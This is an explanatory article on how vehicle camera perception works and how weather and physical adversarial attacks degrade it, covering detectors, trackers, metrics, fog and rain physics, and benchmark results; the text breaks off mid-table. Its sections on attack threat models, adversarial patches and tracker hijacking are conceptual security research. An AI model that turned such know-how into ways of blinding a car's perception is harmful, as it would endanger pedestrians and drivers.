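# Physical attacks on camera-based perception and robustness to adverse weather

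## How camera-based perception works and what counts as an attack

Driver-assistance systems, self-driving cars and many robots use cameras to find obstacles, read signs and follow lanes. Cameras are cheap and record fine detail, but they need a clear view, which rain, fog, snow, ice, dirt and scratches can partly obscure. A person can also create such disturbances on purpose to make the software miss a pedestrian or report an obstacle on an empty road. Robustness research measures and reduces the harm from ordinary conditions, while security research studies deliberate disturbances. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 security papers and 35 robustness papers on vehicle cameras and found that the two groups worked with little awareness of each other.

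Both start from the perception system, the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects, signs, lanes and distances.

### From the lens to the brakes

As an illustration, suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 60 metres ahead. At that speed, it will reach the pedestrian in 4.3 seconds. Stopping takes about 14 metres of hard braking on dry asphalt, so the system has roughly 3.3 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking.

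Light from the pedestrian passes through a protective cover or windscreen and then the lens, and lands on the image sensor. The sensor's elements register only brightness, so a mosaic of colour filters lies on top, most often the Bayer pattern of one red, one blue and two green filters in each block of four. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, suppresses noise, adjusts tones and rescales the picture. As Kühr and colleagues describe, the software often uses the finished picture to set the exposure for later ones. A bright smear in one corner can therefore darken a pedestrian elsewhere in the frame.

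The pedestrian occupies very little of this picture. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall at 60 metres is about 47 pixels high and 14 wide. Software often shrinks the image before analysing it. For example, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) ran their detectors on images 640 pixels wide in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. At that width, the pedestrian is about 16 pixels high and 5 wide.

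The detector comes next. It is a neural network that marks objects in the image. For each object, it outputs a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The system discards every box that scores below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the pedestrian's box scores 0.72, the box goes on to the next stage. If drizzle lowers the score to 0.45, the system discards the box, even though the network responded to the person.

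Detections can appear and disappear from one frame to the next, so driving software does not normally act on a single frame. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object and estimates its speed. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the common design. The tracker predicts where each known object will be in the next frame, matches the prediction to the new box that overlaps it best, and corrects its estimate. It opens a new track only after several detections in a row, and deletes a track only after a long run of frames without one. At 30 frames per second, settings recommended in earlier work come to 6 frames to open a track and 60 to delete one. The car in the example would travel 2.8 metres while the tracker confirms the pedestrian, and 28 metres between losing detection of the pedestrian and deleting the track.

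These two numbers determine how much a weak detector matters. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in 90% of frames, each independent of the last. Six detections in a row then take about nine frames on average, during which the car travels 4 metres. If the detector finds the pedestrian in only half the frames, the average wait is about 14 times as long. It lasts 126 frames, or 4.2 seconds, and the car covers 58 of the 60 metres. This is only a rough guide, because real frames are not independent and a pedestrian gets easier to detect as the car approaches.

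The planner uses the tracks to predict where everything will move and to choose a path, and a control unit turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking commands. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, point out that each stage relies on correct output from the stage before it. If a pedestrian is missing from the tracks, the planner has no reason to brake. If the tracks include a pedestrian who does not exist, the car may brake hard in front of the traffic behind it.

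### Counting the errors

A missed detection is a real object that the system fails to report. A false detection, or phantom obstacle, is a reported object that does not exist. The box a system draws around an object never matches the true box perfectly, so evaluators count the object as found if the two boxes overlap enough. They usually measure overlap by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The standard minimum is 0.5.

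Take a test set with 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 90 of them and also reports 10 pedestrians where nobody stands. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that it finds: 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are right: 90 of 100 reports, which here also happens to be 90%. Changing the threshold might give results like these (the numbers are invented):

| Confidence threshold | Found | Missed | False detections | Recall | Precision |
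|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 60 | 96% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 2 | 70% | 97% |

Raising the threshold removes both true and false reports. Here it removes eight false reports but also causes the detector to miss 20 people. A manufacturer that wants fewer needless emergency stops must accept lower recall unless it builds a better detector.

Researchers mostly report a score that covers the full range of confidence thresholds. They plot precision against recall as the threshold varies, and the area under the curve is the average precision for one class. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on hidden triggers in detectors, uses both common versions: mAP50 requires an overlap of 0.5, and mAP50:95 averages over requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. mAP is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor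 guide to whether a car will detect a pedestrian at 60 metres. A car runs at one threshold, and a mean over all classes and distances can stay fairly high even when the detector misses small, distant people.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody chose to make a model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress that an adversary must have supplied the input, but the image itself need not be special. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a narrower description, in which the altered input also resembles the original. The broader one fits weather better, because fog can change an image noticeably and people will still expect to see it. Adversarial weather falls under Gilmer and colleagues' category of "non-suspicious" input, where the attacker may present anything that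 a human would take for real. It is a weather-like disturbance whose position, shape or density somebody chose to make a model err.

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and access. In the running example, the attacker might want to cause a missed detection, know nothing about the car's software and have access to the roadside but not the camera. Kühr and colleagues also rate the equipment, expertise and working distance that an attack requires, following the automotive security standard ISO 21434.

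Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change lowers the pedestrian's score fastest. NIST defends this strong assumption as a test of the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but may still be able to feed the model inputs and observe its outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker works from: confidence scores, final decisions only, or a substitute model on which they prepare the attack in the hope that it carries over to the target. Black-box attacks can still be dangerous. Every physical-world attack in the highest risk group of Kühr and colleagues was a black-box attack.

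A simulated attack edits images in software. A physical attack uses real objects, light or lenses, and a real camera records the result. Papers blur this line. Liang and colleagues call their patches (printable patterns worn on the chest) physical, but they pasted every one into the images digitally, and they say so; by the definition here the attack is simulated. The difference can be enormous. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, stuck printed patches on seven objects, three of them road signs, and compared photographs with software overlays of the same patches. At less than a metre and more than 45 degrees off-centre, the overlay predicted success in 60% of views. The printed patches managed 0.2%. Viewed nearly head-on from the same distance, the overlay erred the other way, predicting 50% where the real figure was 63%. (The target was an image classifier, which only names what a picture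 shows, so the exact figures do not carry over to a car's detector.)

### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack produces the intended error, so it depends on which trials are counted. Suppose a camera records 100 frames of the pedestrian. The detector misses 20 of them without an attack and 50 with it, including the same 20. The plain success rate is 50%. Yuan and Zhang would subtract the failures that happen anyway and report an "attack gain" of 30 percentage points. Liang and colleagues count only the frames that the detector gets right under a harmless control, a plain grey patch of the same size. If the detector also got the same 80 frames right under that control, their figure would be 30 of 80, or 37.5%.

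The choice of control matters more for adversarial weather than for stickers, because ordinary rain already causes missed detections. A fair test compares adversarial rain with ordinary rain of the same density. A comparison with a clear day would count misses that ordinary rain also causes as effects of the attack.

The denominator of the success rate can change even within one paper. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides by all frames for attacks that hide or create a sign, but only by correctly detected frames for attacks that change what a sign appears to be. The success rate also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. When Liang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7 for YOLO11s, a small detector, the success rate of their patch rose from 67.2% to 83.8%, because the patch did not have to lower the score as far.

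None of these rates measures what the car does. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) therefore tests the complete product and counts an attack as failed if the car displays the stop sign before passing it, however many frames were misread along the way. Trackers widen the gap between these rates and the car's behavior. Jia and colleagues calculated that an attack that only hides an object must succeed in at least 98% of frames to erase an established track, because it needs about 60 consecutive successes. They also found that shifting the object's bounding box for three frames, so that the tracker followed a false path, worked nearly every time on 20 recorded driving clips. The 98% figure is reassuring only if misses are scattered, because a smear that stays over a pedestrian easily causes 60 misses in a row.

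### Where the disturbance sits, and whether anyone chose it

One way to classify disturbances is by whether they are on an object, in the air, or on the camera. Snow on a sign or a sticker on a shirt moves with that object in the image, grows as the car approaches, and affects every car that passes. Rain, fog, falling snow, spray and dust are airborne disturbances between the camera and the scene. Drops and flakes change from frame to frame, and fog hides more of a distant pedestrian than of a near one. Water, ice, dirt or damage on the lens or its cover is called an adherent disturbance. It affects only one camera and can cover the same part of the image in frame after frame. The location of a disturbance largely determines which remedies can work. For example, a wiper can clear water from the lens cover but can't clear snow from a sign.

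The other distinction is whether a disturbance arises by chance or somebody chooses it. An average is informative for chance disturbances. If a detector keeps 90% recall over a thousand random patterns of drops, an engineer can estimate how often it will fail next winter. An attacker, however, looks for the one pattern in the thousand that hides the pedestrian, and the average gives almost no information about whether that pattern exists. The car industry draws a similar line. Yan and Yin place adversarial examples under cybersecurity, as distinct from "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards in systems that work as designed but not well enough for the conditions. They suggest using attacks as test cases there too, which seems sensible as long as nobody takes the worst case as an estimate of how often the system will fail.

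Some cases are harder to classify, such as when somebody throws mud at a camera. The mud is deliberately aimed at the lens, so this is an attack under the broad definition of Gilmer and colleagues. But the thrower doesn't control where each splash lands. The resulting pattern is close to what a muddy road produces, so tests with ordinary mud should predict the damage fairly well. This is sabotage but not adversarial weather, and it may be the more likely threat. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and fools the system every time.

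Snow left covering a sign is a disturbance on the object that arose by chance. A road authority that fails to clear it has neglected its duty but has not carried out an attack. It becomes an attack if someone brushes away part of the snow so that the remainder misleads a sign-recognition system, because that person has chosen the shape. An intermediate case is an attacker who touches nothing but picks a junction where the sign is already unreadable. The attacker chose the location but not the pattern of snow, so ordinary snow tests still apply, but only those on the least readable signs.

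An accidentally scratched lens counts as an adherent disturbance rather than an attack, even if the scratch hides pedestrians as well as a designed mark could. The image alone cannot show whether a scratch was accidental, since a deliberate one might look identical. The car should slow down or warn the driver in either case, because it has lost part of its view. The cause matters to anyone estimating how many other cars will develop the same fault.

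## What rain, fog, snow and ice do to the image

Fog reduces contrast by turning a pedestrian and the background nearly the same pale grey, so the pedestrian can vanish from the image. Falling raindrops and snowflakes leave streaks and break up fine detail, each for about one frame. Fog and falling rain or snow are airborne disturbances. Adherent disturbances, such as water, ice or dirt on the lens, can blur or block a whole region of the image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults, lists snow in the air and ice on the lens separately, although one storm can cause both.

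### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets about 1 to 10 micrometres across, too small for a camera to distinguish individually. *Rainfall intensity estimations based on degradation characteristics of images* (Kanazawa and Uchida, 2025) describes their two effects on an image. Droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from the pedestrian to the camera, and droplets along the line of sight scatter daylight into the lens. This extra light, called airlight, whitens the pedestrian's image because the droplets are large compared with the wavelength of light and scatter all colours about equally.

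Koschmieder's model, which dates from 1924, combines the two effects:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

- J is the brightness that a pixel would have in clear air.
- I is the brightness that the camera records.
- A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it.
- t is the transmission, the share of light that travels from the object to the camera without scattering. It is 1 in perfectly clear air and approaches 0 in deep fog.
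- d is the distance to the object in metres.
- β is the extinction coefficient, which expresses how strongly each metre of air weakens the light.

Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. At that distance βd equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so β is 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 150 metres, β is 0.02 per metre. For the pedestrian 60 metres ahead, βd is 1.2 and t is exp(−1.2), or 0.30.

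Suppose the pedestrian's coat would have a brightness of 40 in clear air, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the wall just behind it 120. The fog has a brightness of 200. In the fog, the coat's brightness becomes 0.30 × 40 + 0.70 × 200 = 152, and the wall's becomes 176. The difference between them shrinks from 80 levels to 24, or 30% of its original value. It is even less noticeable than that figure suggests, because both are also much brighter. The difference divided by the sum of the two brightnesses falls from 0.50 to 0.07.

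Measurements support the model. In *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) photographed panels that reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light in a 30-metre fog chamber. As the fog thickened, the palest panel looked darker, the darkest looked brighter and the middle one hardly changed. Results were similar for fog with small droplets and fog with larger ones.

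By definition, fog means a visibility below 1 kilometre, as *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) explains. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses 165, 100 and 50 metres for light, moderate and dense fog. The model gives these values for the pedestrian:

| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 60 m | Contrast left at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 84% | 91% |
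| 165 m | 0.018 | 34% | 58% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 30% | 55% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 17% | 41% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 3% | 17% |

In the densest of these fogs, the pedestrian is practically invisible at 60 metres. At 30 metres the contrast rises to 17%, the same as in moderate fog at 60 metres. But at 50 km/h, driving from 60 to 30 metres away takes 2.2 of the about 3.3 seconds the car had to detect the pedestrian and start braking.

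The model treats fog as uniform, though real fog is often patchy. It also assumes a single value of A for the whole picture, which generally holds only by day. At night the airlight comes from lamps and is brightest around them. Bijelic and colleagues put a car with its high beams on at the far end of their chamber. Although visibility was 50 to 60 metres, their standard camera could not make out objects in front of the car or near it, because the fog had spread each headlight into a large bright blob. A pedestrian crossing in front of an oncoming car at night could therefore be much harder to detect than the table suggests.

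### Why a sharper sensor does not restore the contrast

Fog reduces an image's contrast much more than it blurs the image. *Resolution loss without imaging blur* (Treibitz and Schechner, 2012) attributes the loss of contrast mainly to airlight, which is ambient light that the fog scatters into the camera. Adding pixels does not restore that contrast. If a pedestrian is 47 pixels high in the image and their coat differs from the wall behind them by 24 brightness levels, a sensor with four times as many pixels would record the pedestrian 94 pixels high, but the coat and the wall would still differ by 24 levels.

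Software can stretch those 24 levels back to 80, which would recover the scene almost perfectly if the picture had no noise. Real pictures contain noise, partly because photons arrive at random moments. Two pixels aimed at the same grey wall therefore record slightly different values, and no improvement in the camera can prevent this. Airlight adds photons, and hence noise, but no information about the pedestrian. Software can subtract the average airlight but not its random variation.

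Suppose the noise is 4 levels. The difference between coat and wall is 20 times the noise in clear air, but at most 6 times in the fog. Stretching the contrast does not improve this ratio, because it enlarges the difference and the noise equally.

Small details disappear first. A program can average out noise across the many pixels of a large object, but not across a detail two pixels wide. Treibitz and Schechner show this with photographs of a city in mist. At 2 kilometres, the outlines of the buildings are visible after contrast stretching, but the windows are not. At 3.5 kilometres, neither is visible. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian's arms and legs should disappear before the torso, which may matter for a detector that has learned to rely on the outline of a whole person.

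Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit through Atmospheric Scattering Media*, measured the limit of what a camera can make out through fog. In their model, a pattern remains recognisable if its contrast in the image exceeds both about three times the noise and the smallest brightness step the sensor can record. When they photographed a test chart from 16 metres away in a fog chamber, the brightness step set the limit for an 8-bit camera and noise set it for a 16-bit one. A higher-resolution sensor helps with small, distant objects in thin fog, but in dense fog, lower noise and finer brightness steps help more.

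Chen and colleagues also reduced noise by averaging 200 pictures of a chart 5 kilometres away, which extended the range by a factor of 1.2. The pictures took 20 seconds to capture. A car at 50 km/h would travel almost 280 metres in that time, so it could average only a few frames before the scene changed too much.

### Falling rain and snow

A raindrop is about a thousand times as wide as a fog droplet, and it falls fast. Garg and Nayar's *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop* uses a formula in which the speed of the largest drops approaches 9.4 metres per second. At 9 metres per second, a drop falls 27 centimetres during a 30-millisecond exposure. A drop 4 millimetres wide, 2 metres in front of the example car's camera, would cover about 3 pixels if it were still, but its path during the 30-millisecond exposure is more than 200 pixels long, and the camera records the whole path as a streak.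 A 5-millisecond exposure shortens the streak to 37 pixels.

A longer exposure makes each streak fainter as well as longer. In the formula given by *EGVD* (2023), a paper on removing rain from video, a pixel adds up light from the drop while the drop covers it and light from the background for the rest of the exposure. This drop passes any one point in less than half a millisecond. If its brightness is 200 and the background's is 80, it raises the pixel by less than 2 levels in a 30-millisecond exposure and by about 11 in a 5-millisecond exposure.

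Making the exposure four times as long also lets four times as many drops cross each pixel, and each contributes a quarter as much light. Because drops arrive at random, their combined effect fluctuates half as much. In measurements from Columbia University, at exposures from 8 to 125 milliseconds, the visibility of rain likewise fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the exposure time.

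Garg and Nayar, in *When Does a Camera See Rain?*, show that a suitable exposure time and depth of field can make rain fade or even vanish from a picture. This works better for a fixed camera than for one on a car, because the car's movement during the exposure blurs the image. In a 30-millisecond exposure the example car moves 42 centimetres, which would smear a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side across about 20 pixels.

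Most rain streaks are brighter than the background behind them, even though water is transparent. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) reports that a drop bends light towards the camera from a field of view about 165 degrees wide, compared with 70 to 100 degrees for a common camera. A drop in front of a dark wall therefore also directs light from the sky into the camera.

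Few drops show up individually, however. The same paper calculates that in very heavy rain, 50 millimetres an hour, only 1.24% of the drops cover a pixel or more. The others merge into a weak fog, so the fog equation applies to them too. Kanazawa and Uchida estimate its extinction coefficient as β = 5.80 × 10⁻⁵ × πQR^0.63, where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and Q, which describes how strongly a drop scatters light, is 2. In heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, β is 0.0028, and the pedestrian at 60 metres keeps 85% of the contrast, about the same as in the thinnest fog. The formula assumes a typical mix of drop sizes for light to moderate rain, so it is only approximate in a downpour. Still, it suggests that rain in the air reduces contrast less than people might expect from driving in it, when much of the water in their view is on the windscreen.

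*Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance* (Bahnsen and Moeslund, 2018) compares published formulas and finds that extinction is roughly three times as great in snow as in rain with the same water content.

Snowflakes fall at about a metre per second, while the example car drives into them at 14 metres per second. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how they therefore seem to fly towards the camera, on paths that spread out from the point the car is heading for. At ordinary frame rates they leave streaks. *EBSnoR* (2022), a paper on removing snow from images, reports that a shorter exposure turns them into spots. Even then, a flake 1 centimetre wide and 1 metre from the camera appears about 17 pixels wide, and the pedestrian is 14 pixels wide, so the flake could hide the person's head or legs for one frame. The next frame usually shows them again, and the tracker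 that Jia and colleagues describe bridges such short gaps easily.

### Snow, water and glare on the road

Once snow has settled on a sign or a lane marking, no light from the paint beneath it reaches the camera. The fog equation does not help here because there is no weakened signal to amplify. Lane markings are especially vulnerable because they are white lines on a dark surface, and even patchy snow turns that surface white. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* that Tesla's Autopilot could manage normal rain or snow as long as the road marks were clear, but struggled when something covered the lane lines. Signs have some protection because they stand upright and some can be recognized by shape. A stop sign is still recognizable as an octagon when snow hides the word on it, but a speed limit sign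 is no use if its number is covered.

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, but a film of water smooths the surface and acts as a mirror. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) explains that when the sun is low and ahead, its reflection can hide the lane markings completely. At night, street lamps cast reflections in white and yellow, the usual colours of road markings, so a wet road can cause false detections as well as missed ones. In one of Bahnsen and Moeslund's surveillance scenes, software marked the reflections of a car's tail lights as an object and missed most of the car.

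Glare can saturate the camera's sensor. Each sensor element can register only a limited amount of light. Beyond that limit it outputs its maximum value, and no processing can recover the lost detail. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists the sun, oncoming headlights and light reflecting off snow or ice as the common sources. Stray light inside the lens also adds a veil of light over a wider area around the saturated pixels, much as airlight does. Software can partly subtract this veil where the pixels are not saturated.

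Spray from other vehicles' tyres resembles a small, dense fog bank. In the fog equation, contrast loss depends on β multiplied by the distance through the cloud, so ten metres of spray with a β of 0.12 removes as much contrast as 60 metres of the 150-metre fog. The cloud hangs behind the vehicle that raised it, so a following car may lose contrast on the vehicle it most needs to track. Some of the water and mud also lands on the lens.

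### Water, ice and dirt on the lens

A raindrop on the camera's cover acts as a lens. If it were in focus, it would show a tiny fisheye picture of the surroundings. *Adherent Raindrop Modeling, Detection and Removal in Video* (You, Tan and colleagues, 2015) measured real drops and found that they shrink the scene by a factor of around 20 to 30. But a driving camera focuses on the distant road, and the drop is only centimetres away, so it appears as a soft-edged blur.

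The blur is much wider than the drop because a pixel gathers light through the whole opening of the camera's lens. Some of that light passes beside the drop and still comes from the pedestrian. The rest passes through the drop, which mixes in light from a large part of the scene. You et al. model the pixel's brightness as I = (1 − α)I_e + αI_r, where I_e is the pixel's brightness without the drop, I_r is the brightness of the light that comes through the drop, and α is the share of the pixel's light path that the drop covers.

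Suppose the example camera has a focal length of 6 millimetres, a lens opening 3 millimetres wide, and a cover 30 millimetres in front of the lens. A drop 1 millimetre wide covers at most a ninth of the opening, so α never exceeds 0.11. Its blur is faint and about 220 pixels wide, and a pedestrian behind it loses little contrast. A drop 4 millimetres wide is larger than the opening. Its blur is almost 390 pixels wide, and α is 1 in the central 55 pixels, where all the light comes through the drop. The pedestrian, 47 pixels high and 14 wide, fits inside this central patch and disappears into an average of the surroundings.

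*Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports that the sharpness of an ordinary camera behind a windscreen dropped strongly when the droplets reached about 2 millimetres. Large objects can still be detected through such a blur. In one example from *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019), a network detected a bus behind a water drop, but the software that marks out the road surface did badly across the smeared area.

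Condensation covers the glass with droplets too small to show up separately. Together they reduce the contrast of the image, as fog does, but by the same proportion at every distance. If condensation halves the contrast of a pedestrian at 60 metres, it also halves that of a pedestrian at 6 metres, so moving closer does not restore contrast as it does in fog. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) points out that the moist air in fog can leave condensation on the lens, so that both reduce contrast at once.

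Ice and mud can block the view entirely. Zhang and colleagues describe snowflakes that melt on the lens and refreeze into an opaque layer. According to Uřičář and colleagues, thick mud dries quickly and stays in the same place in the image, while water and foam move about. Like a drop, a muddy patch has soft edges because the mud near its edge blocks only part of the lens opening.

Drops on a lens can be almost as persistent as mud. According to Bahnsen and Moeslund, a drop stays on a lens for seconds or even minutes, while a rain streak lasts about one frame. You et al. found that no drop moved faster than 0.01 pixels per second on a car travelling at 30 km/h in light rain. At 30 frames per second, a drop that stays for ten seconds affects 300 frames in a row, five times as many as the tracker needs to delete a pedestrian.

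## How much detection is lost in bad weather

Detectors tolerate some loss of contrast, so the physics alone does not show how many objects they will miss. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured the drop in detection directly. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, then tested them on ACDC, a dataset of Swiss roads in fog, rain and snow and at night. Because the training images included none of these conditions, the test measures the effect of domain shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

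Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which finds all objects in a single pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part. Mahin and colleagues compared them with two measures:

- Performance Drop = max(0, (clear mAP50 − weather mAP50) ÷ clear mAP50) × 100%
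- Weather Robustness Index (WRI) = average mAP50 over the four ACDC conditions ÷ clear mAP50

For example, YOLO11m had an mAP50 of 0.682 in clear weather and 0.517 in rain, a drop of 24%. Its mAP50 averaged 0.509 over the four conditions, so its WRI is 0.75.

| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night | WRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.73 |
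| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.69 |

Darkness reduced detection far more than any weather did, and the WRI combines the two. Without the night images, YOLO11m's index would be 0.84. Because the index is a ratio, a detector with a high value does not necessarily work best in bad weather. Faster R-CNN has the highest WRI, but its average score in the four conditions was 0.450, lower than YOLO11m's 0.509.

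The zeros for fog look reassuring until one separates the classes. These are the drops for YOLO11m, with the number of labelled objects in brackets:

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% (2,134) | 6% (7,197) | 0% (2,371) | 22% (2,000) |
| Bus | 0% (23) | 52% (200) | 58% (68) | 78% (57) |
| Truck | 0% (401) | 21% (553) | 38% (173) | 91% (22) |
| Person | 10% (238) | 24% (1,826) | 10% (778) | 35% (829) |

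In fog, the score for people fell by 10%, and the share of people that YOLO11m found fell from 55% to 45%. The average did not reflect this because the score for buses rose from 0.62 to 0.69, based on just 23 buses. The 91% drop for trucks at night is no more reliable than the bus result, since it is based on 22 trucks, of which all three YOLO detectors found five. The rain results are questionable because the paper lists 1,661 rain images, but ACDC contains only 1,000.

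Mahin and colleagues also checked whether confidence scores remained trustworthy, meaning that about 70% of the boxes with a score of 0.7 should be correct. For the YOLO detectors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed at about 2 percentage points or less in all conditions. For Faster R-CNN it grew from 20 points in clear weather to 28 in rain, and for DETR from 44 to 58 at night. This check covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so a pedestrian who gets no box does not affect the result.

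### Separating the weather from the place and the camera

Some of these losses may come from unfamiliar streets and vehicles, because the clear baseline is American and the bad-weather images are Swiss. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021) allows a closer comparison because it pairs images of the same Swiss routes in bad conditions and on clear days, matched by GPS. The dataset has 4,006 labelled images in bad conditions, about 1,000 each for fog, rain, snow and night. Each has a clear counterpart, and 1,503 of those are labelled too. The fog, rain and snow images come only from stretches where those conditions were intense, so the results describe distinctly bad weather rather than an average winter day.

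The labels are also better than usual. Annotators first marked everything they could identify in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the original video to fill in areas they had been unable to interpret. In an ordinary dataset, a person no annotator can make out gets no label, so a detector isn't penalized for missing that person.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets in good weather. Its mAP50 was 25.9% on clear ACDC images and 20.8% on those taken in bad conditions, a relative drop of 20%. A second detector, FCOS, lost 21%. Mahin and colleagues' WRI of 0.80 for Faster R-CNN implies the same average loss, although their average covers four classes instead of eight.

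The two studies differ much more on individual classes. In Sakaridis and colleagues' test, Faster R-CNN's score for buses was almost the same in clear and bad weather (19.4% and 19.6%). This suggests that part of the difficulty Mahin and colleagues' detectors had with buses may have come from the Swiss buses themselves rather than the weather. The scores for pedestrians and cars did not fall either. Almost all of the loss came from two-wheelers and their riders, with scores falling from 32% to 12% for riders, from 27% to 13% for motorcycles and from 24% to 10% for bicycles.

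This comparison also has weaknesses. The traffic differed between the drives, and there may have been few cyclists in the snow. The camera was outside the windscreen on clear days and at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the glass and any water on it contributed to the loss. That is realistic for a car whose camera looks through the windscreen, but the figures do not isolate the effect of fog, rain or snow in the air.

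One detector's losses also predict another's poorly. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) compared three detectors in 4,201 conditions, with the strength of fog and darkness set on numerical scales. YOLO11s had the best score in clear conditions and met a common minimum requirement in 3,007 conditions, compared with 2,266 for Faster R-CNN and 489 for RT-DETR-L, a faster relative of DETR. Yet in one combination of fog and strong darkness, YOLO11s was the only detector that did not meet the requirement. Using one detector's results to predict where another would meet it raised the error from 1% to 34.5%.

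### Other test sets, and fog made by software

Bad weather is rare, which keeps real test sets small. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) report in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* that thick fog occurs during only 0.01% of typical North American driving. They drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They labelled every hundredth frame of the 1.4 million they recorded. This gave them about 1,000 frames in dense fog (visibility below 100 metres), 1,000 in lighter fog, 4,000 in rain or snow and 5,500 in clear weather. They also labelled 1,500 frames from a fog chamber with visibility of 30 to 50 metres.

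*DAWN* (2020) used a simpler method, collecting 1,000 pictures of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand through Google and Bing. Its search terms included "nasty winter weather" and "sandstorm", so the set leans towards dramatic scenes. It mainly tests vehicle detection, since Sakaridis and colleagues count about 400 people in it, compared with 7,900 in ACDC. Foggy Driving, another common test set, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on choosing a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather.

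Small losses in detection are hard to measure with small test sets. If a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, the margin of error from chance alone is about 8 percentage points in either direction, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

Researchers often use Koschmieder's equation to add synthetic fog to clear photographs. This lets them compare exactly the same scene with and without fog, which is impossible with real recordings. Foggy Cityscapes, the usual example, adds uniform fog to Cityscapes images. However, the synthetic fog may not be realistic enough.

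In *FR-DETR*, Nguyen and Le (2026) trained a standard detector, RT-DETR, on everyday photographs with synthetic fog. Its mAP50 was 81.7% on clear test photographs and 80.9% on the same photographs with synthetic fog, but 47.0% on RTTS, a set of real foggy images. Fog does not explain the whole gap, because the real images show different scenes. Still, the synthetic result greatly overestimates how well the detector works on real foggy images. On a third test set with intense fog, rain and snow, an RT-DETR trained for that set reached 19.3%.

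Sakaridis and colleagues found a similar problem with methods that had improved detection in the synthetic fog of Foggy Cityscapes. One method, using the settings developed for that dataset, lowered a detector's score in ACDC's real fog from 19.7% to 17.3%. Synthetic fog is useful for studying how a detector responds as contrast falls, but it cannot replace a test on real roads.

Synthetic rain may be even less reliable if it consists only of streaks in the air, because it leaves out drops on the windscreen and reflections on the wet road. Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, concluded from road tests that drops on the windscreen disturbed their camera more than water in the air.

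### How an average hides a distant pedestrian

An overall score gives distant pedestrians no extra weight. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, 80 of them nearby and 20 about 60 metres away. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
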